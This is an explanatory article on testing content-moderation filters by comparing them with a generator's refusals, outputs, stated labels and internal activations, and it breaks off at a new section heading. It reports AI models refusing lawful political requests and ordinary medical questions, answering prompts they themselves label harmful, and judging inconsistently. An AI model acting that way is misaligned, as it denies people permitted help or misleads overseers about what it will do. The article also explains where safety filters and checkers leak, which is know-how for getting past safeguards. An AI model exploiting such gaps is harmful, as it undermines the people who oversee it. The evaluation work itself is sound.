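# Differential testing of content-moderation classifiers against a generator's judgements

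## Filters, generators and testing without an answer key

Companies that offer a generative AI model to the public usually run a separate classifier, or filter, alongside it. The model, called the generator, writes text or makes images on request. The filter labels text or images as allowed or not allowed under the company's rules. Filters both allow content that breaks the rules and block content that doesn't. The same filter may pass a request for help poisoning someone and block a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is dangerous.

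In differential testing, a tester looks for such errors by giving the same sensitive inputs to the filter and the generator and comparing their judgements. Each difference is a possible fault in one of the two. Software engineers developed the method for programs such as compilers, where it spares them from working out the correct answer to every test, and it has the same advantage in moderation. Few researchers have used the name for work on filters, though *TokenProber* (May 2025), a paper on image generators, describes its test of safety checkers (filters) as "sensitivity-aware differential testing".

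### The path of a request

In the simplest arrangement, a request can stop at three points. An input filter can block it, the generator can decline it because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests, or an output filter can block the generated text or image before the user sees it. In September 2026, OpenAI described the refusals its Astra model learns in post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) and the classifiers around the model as separate layers of safeguards, backed by offline detection of misuse.

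Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, uses classifiers to check both the prompt and the completion (the generator's answer). According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that trips the filter returns an error to the developer's program, while a filtered answer comes back empty or cut short, with a code that gives the content filter as the reason. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message among the filter results. A tester who overlooks that message will record a pass when the filter returned no result.

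OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an image system in which a language model checks each request against policy before the image model receives it. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies, then checks the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the two new image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the safety layers blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image.

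How much the filters block and how much the generator makes harmless depends heavily on the subject. For sexual content, the safety layers blocked 89.1% of the prompts and the generator turned only 10.4% into something harmless; for political content, the figures were 9.2% and 90.4%. A system-wide score like the 1.09% therefore doesn't measure the quality of a filter, because in some categories the generator leaves the filter little to catch.

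It can also be hard to tell from outside which layer stopped a request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes blocks by its classifiers from refusals by the model itself, but both give a developer's program the same stop reason, "refusal". If a classifier acted, a further field names it. A test that compares the filter with the generator has to use that field to tell the two apart.

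### From score to verdict

A filter typically computes a score, and its verdict is "not allowed" if the score is at or above a threshold and "allowed" otherwise. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that developers can call on its own, returns a value between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. The answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer page *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns against reading these values as probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such inputs break the rules. Azure's filter instead rates content as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft sets the threshold at medium by default.

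Suppose that ten prompts reach a filter, and that a careful reader has found four of them harmful. The filter scores the harmful ones 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and the harmless ones 0.60, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With the threshold at 0.50 it flags four prompts, three of them harmful. Its recall, the share of truly harmful inputs that it flags, is 3/4, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 1/6, or about 17%. Other thresholds give other pairs of rates:

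| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |

Every row uses the same scores. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. No threshold classifies all ten prompts correctly, because one harmless prompt scores higher than two of the harmful ones. A wrong verdict can therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which the operator can quickly change, or from scores in the wrong order, which changing the threshold can't fix.

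The denominators of both rates, 4 and 6, also come from the careful reader, not the filter. Without that reader, we would have only a list of ten scores and could not calculate either rate.

### The missing oracle

The reader provides what software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines this as a procedure that tells correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. The paper treats an oracle mathematically as a partial function, which accepts or rejects some behaviours and gives no answer for others. It contrasts this with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that gives the right answer in every case and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. A real oracle is unsound if it accepts wrong behaviour and incomplete if it fails to accept right behaviour.

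For a filter, the ground truth would be the correct label for every sensitive request that anyone could write, in any language and any wording, and no one has such a list. A company has a written policy and some labelled examples. The policy is prose, and Barr and colleagues, reviewing attempts to build oracles from documentation, note that such text is often partial and ambiguous. When nothing better is available, the oracle is a human reader. Barr and colleagues allow that one could regard human oracles as both sound and complete, but correctness then becomes a subjective human assessment, and it takes a lot of work if the reader must check every test.

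Some software faults hardly need an oracle. McKeeman (1998) wrote in *Differential Testing for Software*, "A crash is never the right answer." A filter's errors give no such signal, because a wrong "allowed" looks exactly like a right one.

### McKeeman's compilers

William McKeeman ran into the oracle problem at the computer maker DIGITAL while testing C compilers, which translate source code into a form that a machine can run. His team could generate test programs by the million, but nobody knows what 500 lines of randomly generated C should print, and the only way to find out is to tediously follow the same steps as the computer.

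To test compilers without an answer key, McKeeman gave each test program to several compilers and compared the results. A result that differed from the others might indicate a bug. Most of the work went into making the tests good enough. Random characters exercised only the part of a compiler that splits text into words and symbols, so the team built up through seven levels of test quality. Programs at the higher levels would compile, run, follow the rules of the language and print enough of their internal values to reveal a difference.

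An automatic analyser then sorted the results. It kept a test only if the compiler under test crashed or ran for ever, if some of the compiled programs ended abnormally, or if all of them finished but their output differed. Another program shortened the remaining tests by deleting statements and declarations, rerunning the test after each cut to see whether the fault persisted. This often took 10,000 compilations or more, and reduced programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines that an engineer could read. A person looked at the case only after this reduction, to decide whether the problem was worth reporting.

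Very simple inputs often exposed bugs. The expression `1 ? 1 : 1/0` crashed several compilers, even though the division by zero is in a branch that never runs. One compiler rejected `1 == 1 == 1`, which is valid C. Ten nested parentheses produced a spurious diagnostic, a hundred crashed the compiler, and ten thousand brought down the server. The method exposed new bugs every day it was used at DIGITAL. A difference between two systems does not show which one is at fault, and most of these bugs were in the comparison compilers rather than the one the team had set out to test. The team also found and corrected a significant number in DIGITAL's own code.

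Two C compilers can give different results and both be correct, because the C Standard, which defines the language, leaves certain matters to the compiler's discretion. McKeeman's team dealt with this by regenerating each suspicious program with a check in place of every arithmetic operation and discarding the case if the program had gone outside the standard. The team also printed decimal numbers to only a few significant digits, so that harmless rounding would not count as disagreement. These remedies worked because a written standard specified where compilers had to agree.

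Differential testing uses computer time to save human effort, which is worthwhile only while differences are rare. McKeeman recommended it for software whose quality is already under control. He admitted that developers disliked it, because a team with a long list of known bugs gets no help from a tool that adds more every night. Nor would it help a team whose filter disagreed with its generator on a third of all inputs.

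A second system in this role is called a pseudo-oracle. Davis and Weyuker introduced the term in 1981, before McKeeman's paper, for programs that seemed impossible to test because people had written them to find an answer that nobody yet had. As Barr and colleagues describe it, their pseudo-oracle is another version of the program, produced independently, perhaps by a different team or in a different programming language. The test passes on input x if f₁(x) = f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are the two versions. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for correctness because either version may be wrong.

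With three or more versions, the tester can take a majority vote among their outputs. Designers of fault-tolerant systems call this N-version programming, and McKeeman suggested ranking competing compilers by how often each departed from the majority in a million tests. A filter and a single generator supply only two votes, so there is no majority when they disagree.

### Benchmarks, paraphrases and red teams

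The most common alternative is a labelled benchmark, a fixed set of inputs to which people or another model have already assigned the expected answers. If a model assigned them, the benchmark is a pseudo-oracle whose answers were recorded in advance. A benchmark lets testers calculate recall and false-positive rate by counting, which a list of disagreements does not. However, somebody has to produce the labels, the labels can be wrong, and the rates describe only inputs like those in the set. OpenAI cautions that its image results apply to a fixed adversarial test set and that its automated policy labels may contain errors.

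Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by running one system on two related inputs and checking a relation that must hold between the results. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. A program's results for e^0.3 and e^−0.3 must multiply to 1, so a tester can find a fault without knowing either value. For a filter, the corresponding relation is that rewording a request without changing its meaning must not change the verdict. If the filter flags a request but passes a faithful paraphrase, one of the verdicts is wrong. But a filter that passes both versions of a harmful request still satisfies the relation. Differential testing can catch that consistent error because it compares different systems on the same input, provided that the generator's judgement differs from the filter's.

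Red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make a system misbehave, is mainly a way of finding inputs. A tester can use those inputs in a differential test, which is mainly a way of judging what happens to them. A red team's success proves that a failure exists, but its lack of success proves little, since a more inventive team might have found one. Red-teaming also overlaps with benchmarking. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator in GPT-4o, describes how the company turned thousands of manual red-team conversations into automated evaluations that it could rerun on each configuration of its safeguards.

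### Three premises

The argument for using a generator as a pseudo-oracle for a filter has three premises:

1. The filter's judgement and the generator's judgement answer the same question about an input.
2. Where the two judgements differ, one of them is wrong.
3. The errors of the filter and the generator are not largely shared.

If these conditions hold, each disagreement is an error by either the filter or the generator, and a filter that makes many errors is unlikely to go undetected.

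The premise that one side must be wrong when the filter and generator disagree follows from the premise that both answer the same question, provided every input has one correct label. Let F(x) be the filter's label for an input x, G(x) the generator's, and T(x) the correct one, each either "allowed" or "not allowed". If all three answer the same question and F(x) ≠ G(x), then exactly one of F(x) and G(x) differs from T(x), because there are only two labels. Borderline inputs may not have one correct label. A policy may permit either verdict on them, much as the C Standard permits more than one behaviour for some constructs, but policies seldom define such cases as precisely.

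The premise about shared errors matters because the test discards every input where the filter and the generator agree, F(x) = G(x), as McKeeman's analyser did, including inputs that both misjudge. A short list of disagreements might therefore mean that the filter is good, or that it and the generator make many of the same mistakes.

McKeeman could assume that his compilers were doing the same task, since all of them were supposed to implement C. A filter and a generator have no such shared specification. A developer trains the filter to apply category labels, and trains the generator to be useful and write well, but also to decline some requests. Microsoft's definition of violent content includes language that describes weapons. A museum's label for a medieval crossbow fits that definition, though presumably at a low severity, and a generator has no reason to refuse to write it. Conversely,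 Anthropic says that its models decline some requests for policy reasons unrelated to its classifiers. The tester must also decide what counts as the generator's judgement, since a generator can refuse a request, answer it harmlessly, or label it when asked.

What a filter is meant to decide may even depend on which generator it is paired with. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that when the classifiers on the company's newer models decline a request, another Claude model can usually still answer it. Anthropic's chat product re-runs many blocked requests on a less capable model by default, though it blocks outright any attempt to extract a model's internal reasoning. In this setting, "not allowed" means something like "not from this model", which is a different verdict from "harmful".

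The red-team data on GPT-4o's image generator give some idea of how far a company's filters and its chat model can disagree. OpenAI scored the system first with its filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added. The score for avoiding output that broke policy rose from 0.955 to 0.971, but the score for not refusing acceptable requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856. The chat model was evidently refusing requests that the filters had allowed, and by OpenAI's own labels many of those requests were acceptable. A tester who treated every refusal as correct would have wrongly counted those acceptable requests as misses by the filters.

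## What counts as the generator's judgement

A filter returns a label, but a generator returns text or an image, which a tester has to convert to "allowed" or "not allowed" before comparing the two. There are at least four ways to do this, and they often give different labels for the same model and request. The premise that both labels measure the same property of an input therefore depends on the method the tester picks.

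### One request, four readings

Suppose a user types "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" without saying who they are or why they are asking. They could be a nurse, a worried parent or someone planning an overdose.

The refusal judgement is based on whether the generator declines to answer. The tester sends the question as a user would, and a refusal detector labels the reply "not allowed" if it is a refusal and "allowed" otherwise. The detector may be a list of stock phrases, a trained classifier or a language model with instructions. This method needs only ordinary access to the generator. It misleads when the generator declines for a reason other than harm, such as lacking a tool the request needs. It also misleads when the generator answers but leaves out the risky part, as it might here by repeating the advice on the packet and urging the user to ring a poisons line.

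The output judgement is based on whether the reply itself is harmful. An output grader, which can be a person or a model, decides this by checking the reply against a policy. A polite refusal is harmless, so when a generator correctly refuses a plainly harmful request, the refusal judgement is "not allowed" but the output judgement is "allowed". The output judgement is well suited to testing an output filter, which examines the same text. It is less suited to testing an input filter. A harmful reply is some evidence that the filter should have blocked the request, but a harmless reply doesn't show that blocking it would have been wrong, because a generator can turn a harmful request into something harmless, as OpenAI's image system often did.

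To get the stated judgement, the tester wraps the question in a classification prompt, which tells the generator to label it as harmful or not instead of answering it. This is the closest match to a filter's task, especially if the prompt includes the filter's written policy. However, the generator doesn't have to act on its label. Users of the finished product never ask for one, so the stated judgement describes the model's behaviour on a task it may not perform outside the test.

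The internal judgement is a score that the tester computes from the generator's activations, the intermediate numbers in its network as it processes the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, start by running 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests through a model. In each layer of the network they record the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of every request, then average them to get a harmful centre and a harmless centre. The score for a new request x is

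Δ(x) = (1/L) Σₗ [cos(hₗ, aₗ) − cos(hₗ, bₗ)]

where L is the number of layers, hₗ stands for the activations that x produces in layer l, and aₗ and bₗ are the harmful and harmless centres for that layer. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A positive Δ means that the request lies closer, on average, to the harmful examples, and it counts as "not allowed".

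If the paracetamol question had an average similarity of 0.62 to the harmful centres and 0.60 to the harmless ones, Δ would be +0.02, which gives the same label as +0.20. Zhao and colleagues use zero as the threshold because it is easy to interpret, but they acknowledge that the best value may lie elsewhere, since the two groups probably overlap. The tester also needs the model's weights, so for most commercial generators only the developer can use this method.

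The four readings of the paracetamol question might come out like this:

| Judgement | What the tester observes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The generator answers, with a warning | Allowed |
| Output | The grader finds only safety advice in the reply | Allowed |
| Stated | Asked for a label, the generator replies "harmful" | Not allowed |
| Internal | Δ = +0.02 | Not allowed |

None of the rows has to be a mistake, because a risky question can have a safe answer. If the filter blocks the question, the generator disagrees with the filter under the refusal or output judgement, and the tester has a possible false positive to investigate. Under the stated or internal judgement, the generator agrees with the filter, and the test discards the case. The results differ only because the tests define G(x) differently.

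### Answering what they label harmful

Models often answer requests that they label harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) measured this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* using BELLS, a benchmark they built mainly to compare filters. Its 990 basic prompts are split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and the harmful ones are spread evenly across 11 categories such as fraud and privacy. GPT-4 proposed the labels, and two AI safety experts reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts. The team then made more than 5,000 disguised versions, so the benchmark varies both how harmful a request is and how much its wording hides this.

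The stated judgements came from general-purpose models told to output 0 for a benign prompt, 1 for a harmful one and nothing else. These labels did not always match what the models did when they received prompts in the ordinary way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had correctly labelled harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than 50%. General-purpose models that gave such labels outscored the dedicated filters on BELLS, so bad labelling is not an obvious explanation for the mismatch.

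Mariaccia and colleagues' summary describes these percentages as harmful prompts that the models answered, but according to its caption, the chart behind them also counts prompts that a model labelled benign and then refused. If the chart adds the two together, the share of harmful prompts answered is lower. They also don't say how they decided that a reply was a refusal. In addition, a model can answer a prompt without helping with anything harmful. One of the borderline prompts in BELLS asks where to get a free copy of Photoshop. A model could label it harmful, then answer by pointing to the maker's free trial, and the measure would treat this as incoherent. The experiments date from early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models, though any tester can check a new model for the gap between labelling and acting.

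The stated judgement also depends on what the model takes "harmful" to mean, which the BELLS prompt didn't define. All six general-purpose models that Mariaccia and colleagues compared by category flagged every harmful prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but they flagged only 3.3% to 30% of the expert-advice prompts that the benchmark counts as harmful. A tester who compared a filter with these models' judgements would find many disagreements about expert advice, mostly because the prompt didn't define the word.

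### Refusing what they label innocuous

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found what looks like the opposite contradiction while studying political refusals in ten models, including DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen from Chinese developers. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity on 18 topics. The requests varied in whether the user wanted to organise other people or only express a view, whether the view supported or opposed the government, and whether the events took place in China, another country or an invented place. Versions of the same request for different places differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

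In English, the four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, compared with 24.0% of those about other countries and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi helped to plan a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. The American models showed the same tendency more weakly, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries. A filter designed to catch violence or fraud would rightly pass all these requests. If refusals were treated as the generator's judgement, each one would count as a disagreement with the filter but would not be evidence that the filter was wrong.

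Liu and colleagues then asked the four Chinese-developed models to classify the requests instead of acting on them. They asked in Chinese, using two wordings, how much potential each request had for collective action. DeepSeek answered "non-mobilizing" 211 times, and in 74 of those cases (35.1%) it had refused to act on the request. The corresponding shares were 17.6% for Qwen3.8 Max and 7.9% for Kimi K2.6.

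The 211 cases are pairs of a request and a wording, so one refusal can count twice, and the 74 may come from as few as 37 requests. The labels come from Chinese prompts, but the refusals come from English ones. This matters because the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about foreign countries was about 62 percentage points in English and 18 in Chinese. Liu and colleagues call the estimate provisional and plan to replace it with one based entirely on Chinese prompts.

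A bigger difficulty is that "non-mobilizing" doesn't mean "harmless". A model can correctly classify a critical essay as unlikely to bring people together and still refuse to write it, because its developer also trained it to avoid criticizing the government. The result shows that refusals don't follow this label. To show a true reversal of the BELLS finding, someone would have to ask the same models whether the requests were harmful.

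Sometimes the generator states no judgement. Mariaccia and colleagues left Meta's Llama models out of their results because every version they tried failed to answer the harm question more than half the time. Doubao refused to classify 62 of 432 political items, and 61 of those refusals were among the 72 attempts that concerned organising people in China. A tester who drops the missing labels would lose most of the attempts in that group, and one who counts them as "allowed" would be inventing judgements.

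### Generator-validator consistency

Researchers had noticed such contradictions in other tasks before BELLS. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, named the problem and introduced a way to measure it. They use a generator query to get an answer from a model and a validator query to have the same model check it. The model is consistent on that example if the two results match.

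A model could get a perfect score on a naive version of this measure by approving everything. To prevent this, Li and colleagues randomly asked the model for either a correct answer (r = 1) or a deliberately wrong one (r = −1) in some of their tasks. The model then judged the answer true (v = 1) or false (v = −1), and the example counted as consistent only if v = r. A model that always approves therefore scores about 50%. In other tasks the model chose between two options in random order, with the same effect. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time across five tasks, and Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, 59.9% across six.

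In one task, the model had to answer a dangerous question in either a harmless or a harmful way, then say whether its answer was harmful. Alpaca-30B was consistent in 51.6% of cases, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues left the GPT models out of this task because those models gave the same stock reply to every input. The task compares a model's output with its stated judgement of that output, and stock replies leave nothing meaningful to compare.

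These are old models, and their inconsistency could be reduced. When Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent examples, its score on the harm task rose to 82.8% after three rounds. They point out that a model can be consistent and wrong both times, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. But a consistent generator leaves the tester with less need to choose between definitions of its judgement.

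Comparing yes-or-no answers can also hide differences in the underlying scores. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) defined the gap between generator and validator over every candidate answer, not just the one the model gives. For each candidate, they computed the log-odds that the model would produce it and the log-odds that the model would say "yes" if asked whether it was right. They then measured the correlation between the two scores. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, agrees that a poodle is a mammal but is relatively unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

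On questions of this type, the correlation was 0.76 across all candidates, but only 0.55 among the correct ones and 0.45 among the incorrect ones. Much of the overall agreement evidently came from telling right answers from wrong ones. There was less agreement about how strongly to favour each answer.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested models with two or three billion parameters on word meanings, next-word prediction and general knowledge. None of their tasks involved harm, but the distinction between labels and scores still applies to moderation. A filter's disagreements with a generator, like its errors, can come from its threshold or from how it ranks requests, and a tester needs scores to tell which. The generator's stated judgement can provide a score if the developer's interface reveals the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but a single refusal provides only a label.

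### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests why a model might label a request one way but act on it in another. They examined two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, all open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They looked at each model at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that a chat format adds after the user's words.

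When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. When it refused a harmless request, its activations at that point resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model refused the request.

Resemblance doesn't prove that a model uses the information, so Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations. They defined a "harmfulness direction" as the difference between the harmful and harmless centres, and a "refusal direction" as the difference between the centres for refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. These results alone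 don't rule out that the two directions are versions of the same thing.

To separate them, the team designed a question for which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction began to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's stated label, whereas the refusal direction mostly changed its tendency to refuse. This fits the mismatch in BELLS, although nobody has shown that the much larger models in that study work the same way.

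A tester needs to know whether the internal judgement is right when the refusal judgement is wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this on harmless requests that each model had refused and harmful ones that it had accepted, and compared the internal judgement with Llama Guard 3, a dedicated filter from Meta. The table gives the percentage of requests that each classified correctly. The refusal judgement would score zero throughout, because the researchers chose only requests where it was wrong.

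| Model | Refused harmless: internal | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 | Accepted harmful: internal | Accepted harmful: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

The internal judgement corrected most of the needless refusals. It did much worse on harmful requests that the two newer models had accepted, missing more than 40% of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that some requests reworded to get past a model's training receive a harmless internal score. However, when they trained models on up to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests, the models refused less often but their internal scores hardly changed. An internal judgement may therefore change less than a refusal when a developer retrains a generator.

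The score still comes from a classifier that someone has built from examples. The harmful examples come from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in subject and style as well as in harm. The score does well on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill the lights in a room, which suggests that it captures more than vocabulary. But it doesn't reflect a particular company's policy unless the tester picks the examples to match.

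### Measuring a refusal

Refusals are the easiest of the four judgements to collect, but they still need interpretation, because a generator usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose it refuses a borderline request 30% of the time. Two testers who each ask once have a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of recording different labels. If they do, a filter with a fixed verdict will agree with the generator in one test and disagree in the other. The remedy is to ask several times and report the share of refusals, though the tester then has to choose a threshold for that share too.

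Testers can reduce variation in the generator's answers by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but some developers' interfaces don't allow this. Liu and colleagues had this problem with Doubao and Kimi when they collected classification labels. They warn that labels from a single attempt may not be reproducible, and suggest repeating the question to measure how stable the answers are.

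The format of the prompt also affects whether a generator refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left out the chat format's closing markers, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100.0% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2. A tester who runs an open model without its standard format may therefore record disagreements with the filter that would not occur in a properly configured product.

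A detector then has to classify the reply. Zhao and colleagues searched for common refusal phrases, a method that takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But a list containing "I cannot" would flag "I cannot recommend this recipe highly enough" and miss a refusal that politely changes the subject. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard, a trained classifier, and compared its labels with human annotation. Liu and colleagues had two language models independently code every reply as full help, partial help or refusal.

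The two reviewers agreed on refusals far better than on partial help. When full and partial help were merged, leaving only helping or refusing, they agreed on 96.6% of 3,436 replies. Chance alone would have produced about 50.9% agreement, given how often each reviewer chose "refusal". Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, is therefore (0.966 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509), or 0.93. When full help, partial help and refusal were separate categories, κ fell to 0.76. At least one reviewer chose "partial" for 408 replies, but both chose it for only five.

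Human coders who read a sample of 480 replies agreed with each other at κ = 0.89, and their consensus matched the machine labels at 0.94. So a well-instructed model can detect refusals about as reliably as people can, at least for this kind of request. The remaining errors were mostly in one direction because one reviewer was more lenient than the other. Settling the disputed cases changed 116 labels to "refusal" and 17 from "refusal" to something else, which raised the overall refusal rate from 42.9% to 45.8%.

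Merging full and partial help makes the labels more reliable but loses information that a tester may need. In Chinese, 23% of answers to political requests were evasive without being outright refusals, for example because they hedged heavily or redirected the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted partial help as non-compliance, the difference between requests about China and those about foreign countries grew from 18.4 to 32.3 percentage points in the Chinese data. How to code partial help depends on the filter's policy. If the policy forbids only the dangerous details, an answer that omits them is not evidence that the request should have been blocked.

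Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals. This is reasonable for a study of what users can obtain, but it would be a mistake in a differential test because the block may come from the filter under test. Counting it as the generator's refusal would then compare the filter with itself and guarantee agreement.

### When the generator cannot refuse

Many image generators cannot state a refusal or a judgement because they produce only pictures. A diffusion model, the type behind Stable Diffusion, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt appears. Used on its own, it treats even a question about harm as a description of something to draw. A tester with access to the model's weights could look for an internal judgement. Otherwise only the output judgement is left, and a third judge, separate from both the filter and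 the generator, has to decide what the picture shows.

The available judges detect different kinds of content. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. The checker converts a finished picture into a list of numbers, compares it with 17 stored lists that each represent a sensitive concept, and blacks the picture out if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. Its developers didn't say what the concepts were, but researchers worked out that all 17 relate to nudity, so violent and gory pictures can pass. The classifier NudeNet also detects only nudity. A third classifier, trained on only 800 images, covers sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures.

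Suppose that a text filter blocks the prompt "a field hospital after the shelling", and that when the tester bypasses the filter, the generator produces a picture of mutilated bodies. NudeNet classifies the picture as harmless, which makes the block seem mistaken, but the classifier with five categories classifies it as violent, which makes the block seem correct. The third judge must therefore cover the same categories as the filter's policy, see the picture before any safety checker blacks it out, and be a different system from the filter under test. If the tester uses Stable Diffusion's own checker to grade pictures in a test of that checker, the two verdicts will always match, and every gory picture that it passes will count as harmless.

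## Which failures appear as disagreement and which as agreement

Each input in a differential test falls into one of four cells, because the filter either flags or passes it and the generator's judgement is either "allowed" or "not allowed". The tester examines the two cells where the verdicts differ and discards the two where they match. The tester can read the generator's judgement from its refusals or from its output, and this choice affects which of the filter's errors are discarded.

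### Comparing the filter with refusals

With refusal judgements, the cells have these meanings:

| | Generator refuses | Generator answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | Agreement. Harmful request: both are right. Harmless request: both are wrong. | Disagreement. Harmful request: the filter caught something the generator would have answered. Harmless request: the filter over-blocked. |
| Filter passes | Disagreement. Harmful request: the filter missed it, but the generator refused. Harmless request: the generator over-refused. | Agreement. Harmful request: a leak. Harmless request: both are right. |

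A leak is a harmful request that the filter passes and the generator answers. Preventing leaks is the main reason to have a filter, but the test counts a leak as agreement because both systems allowed the request. It therefore discards leaks along with the harmless requests that both rightly allowed. When the filter passes a harmful request, the test records a disagreement only if the generator refuses, and in that case the user receives nothing harmful.

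Differential testing misses shared over-caution in the same way. If the filter blocks a nurse's question about a dangerous dose and the generator would have refused it too, the verdicts match, so nobody looks into why the nurse got no answer.

### Comparing the filter with outputs

With output judgements, the tester needs a reply to every request, including those that the filter would have blocked. The cells then mean something else:

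| | Output is harmful | Output is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | Agreement. Harmful request: the filter caught something that would have led to harm. Harmless request: the filter blocked it by mistake, but the reply was harmful anyway. | Disagreement. Harmful request: both sides caught it, or the generator answered safely. Harmless request: the filter over-blocked. |
| Filter passes | Disagreement. Harmful request: a leak. Harmless request: the generator produced harm that nobody asked for. | Agreement. Harmful request: the filter missed it, but the generator refused or answered safely. Harmless request: both are right, or the generator over-refused. |

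When the filter's verdict is compared with a judgement of the generator's output, a leak appears as a disagreement, because the output is harmful and the filter did not flag the request. But this comparison also reports a disagreement when both safeguards work. If the filter flags a request for help poisoning a relative and the generator refuses it, the refusal is judged "allowed", which conflicts with the filter's flag.

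A better grader would not fix this, because a refusal is harmless. The annotation guidelines in *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the filter of that name, define a harmful response by its content, such as hate speech or help with fraud. The paper treats refusal detection as a separate task. Trained filters also grade refusals as harmless. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), two guard models flagged at most 1% of refusal messages.

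If every answer to a harmful request is harmful, then for those requests each agreement in the refusal table is a disagreement in the output table, and vice versa. Neither table shows all of the filter's misses as disagreements.

When a request is harmless, the output is nearly always harmless too, whether the generator answers or refuses. The output table therefore shows a disagreement almost every time the filter flags a harmless request. These disagreements reveal over-blocking by the filter, even where the generator would also have refused, but the table never shows over-refusal by the generator.

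A tester can clear up much of this by recording whether each reply is a refusal, a harmless answer or a harmful answer. A harmful answer to a request the filter passed is usually a leak. If the filter flagged the request and the generator refused, the two verdicts agree. A person still needs to review flagged requests that got harmless answers, because the filter may have over-blocked or the generator may have found a safe way to answer a harmful request.

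Both readings also depend on the tool that produces them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used a list of refusal phrases to label replies from 15 open models. An audit of 135 replies that the list had counted as answers to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words that weren't on the list. A tester with a detector like this would greatly overestimate the number of leaks. Output graders can err in the other direction. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), guard models rely partly on refusal wording when they judge a reply, so they may count a harmful reply that contains such wording as harmless.

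### The same request at three levels of directness

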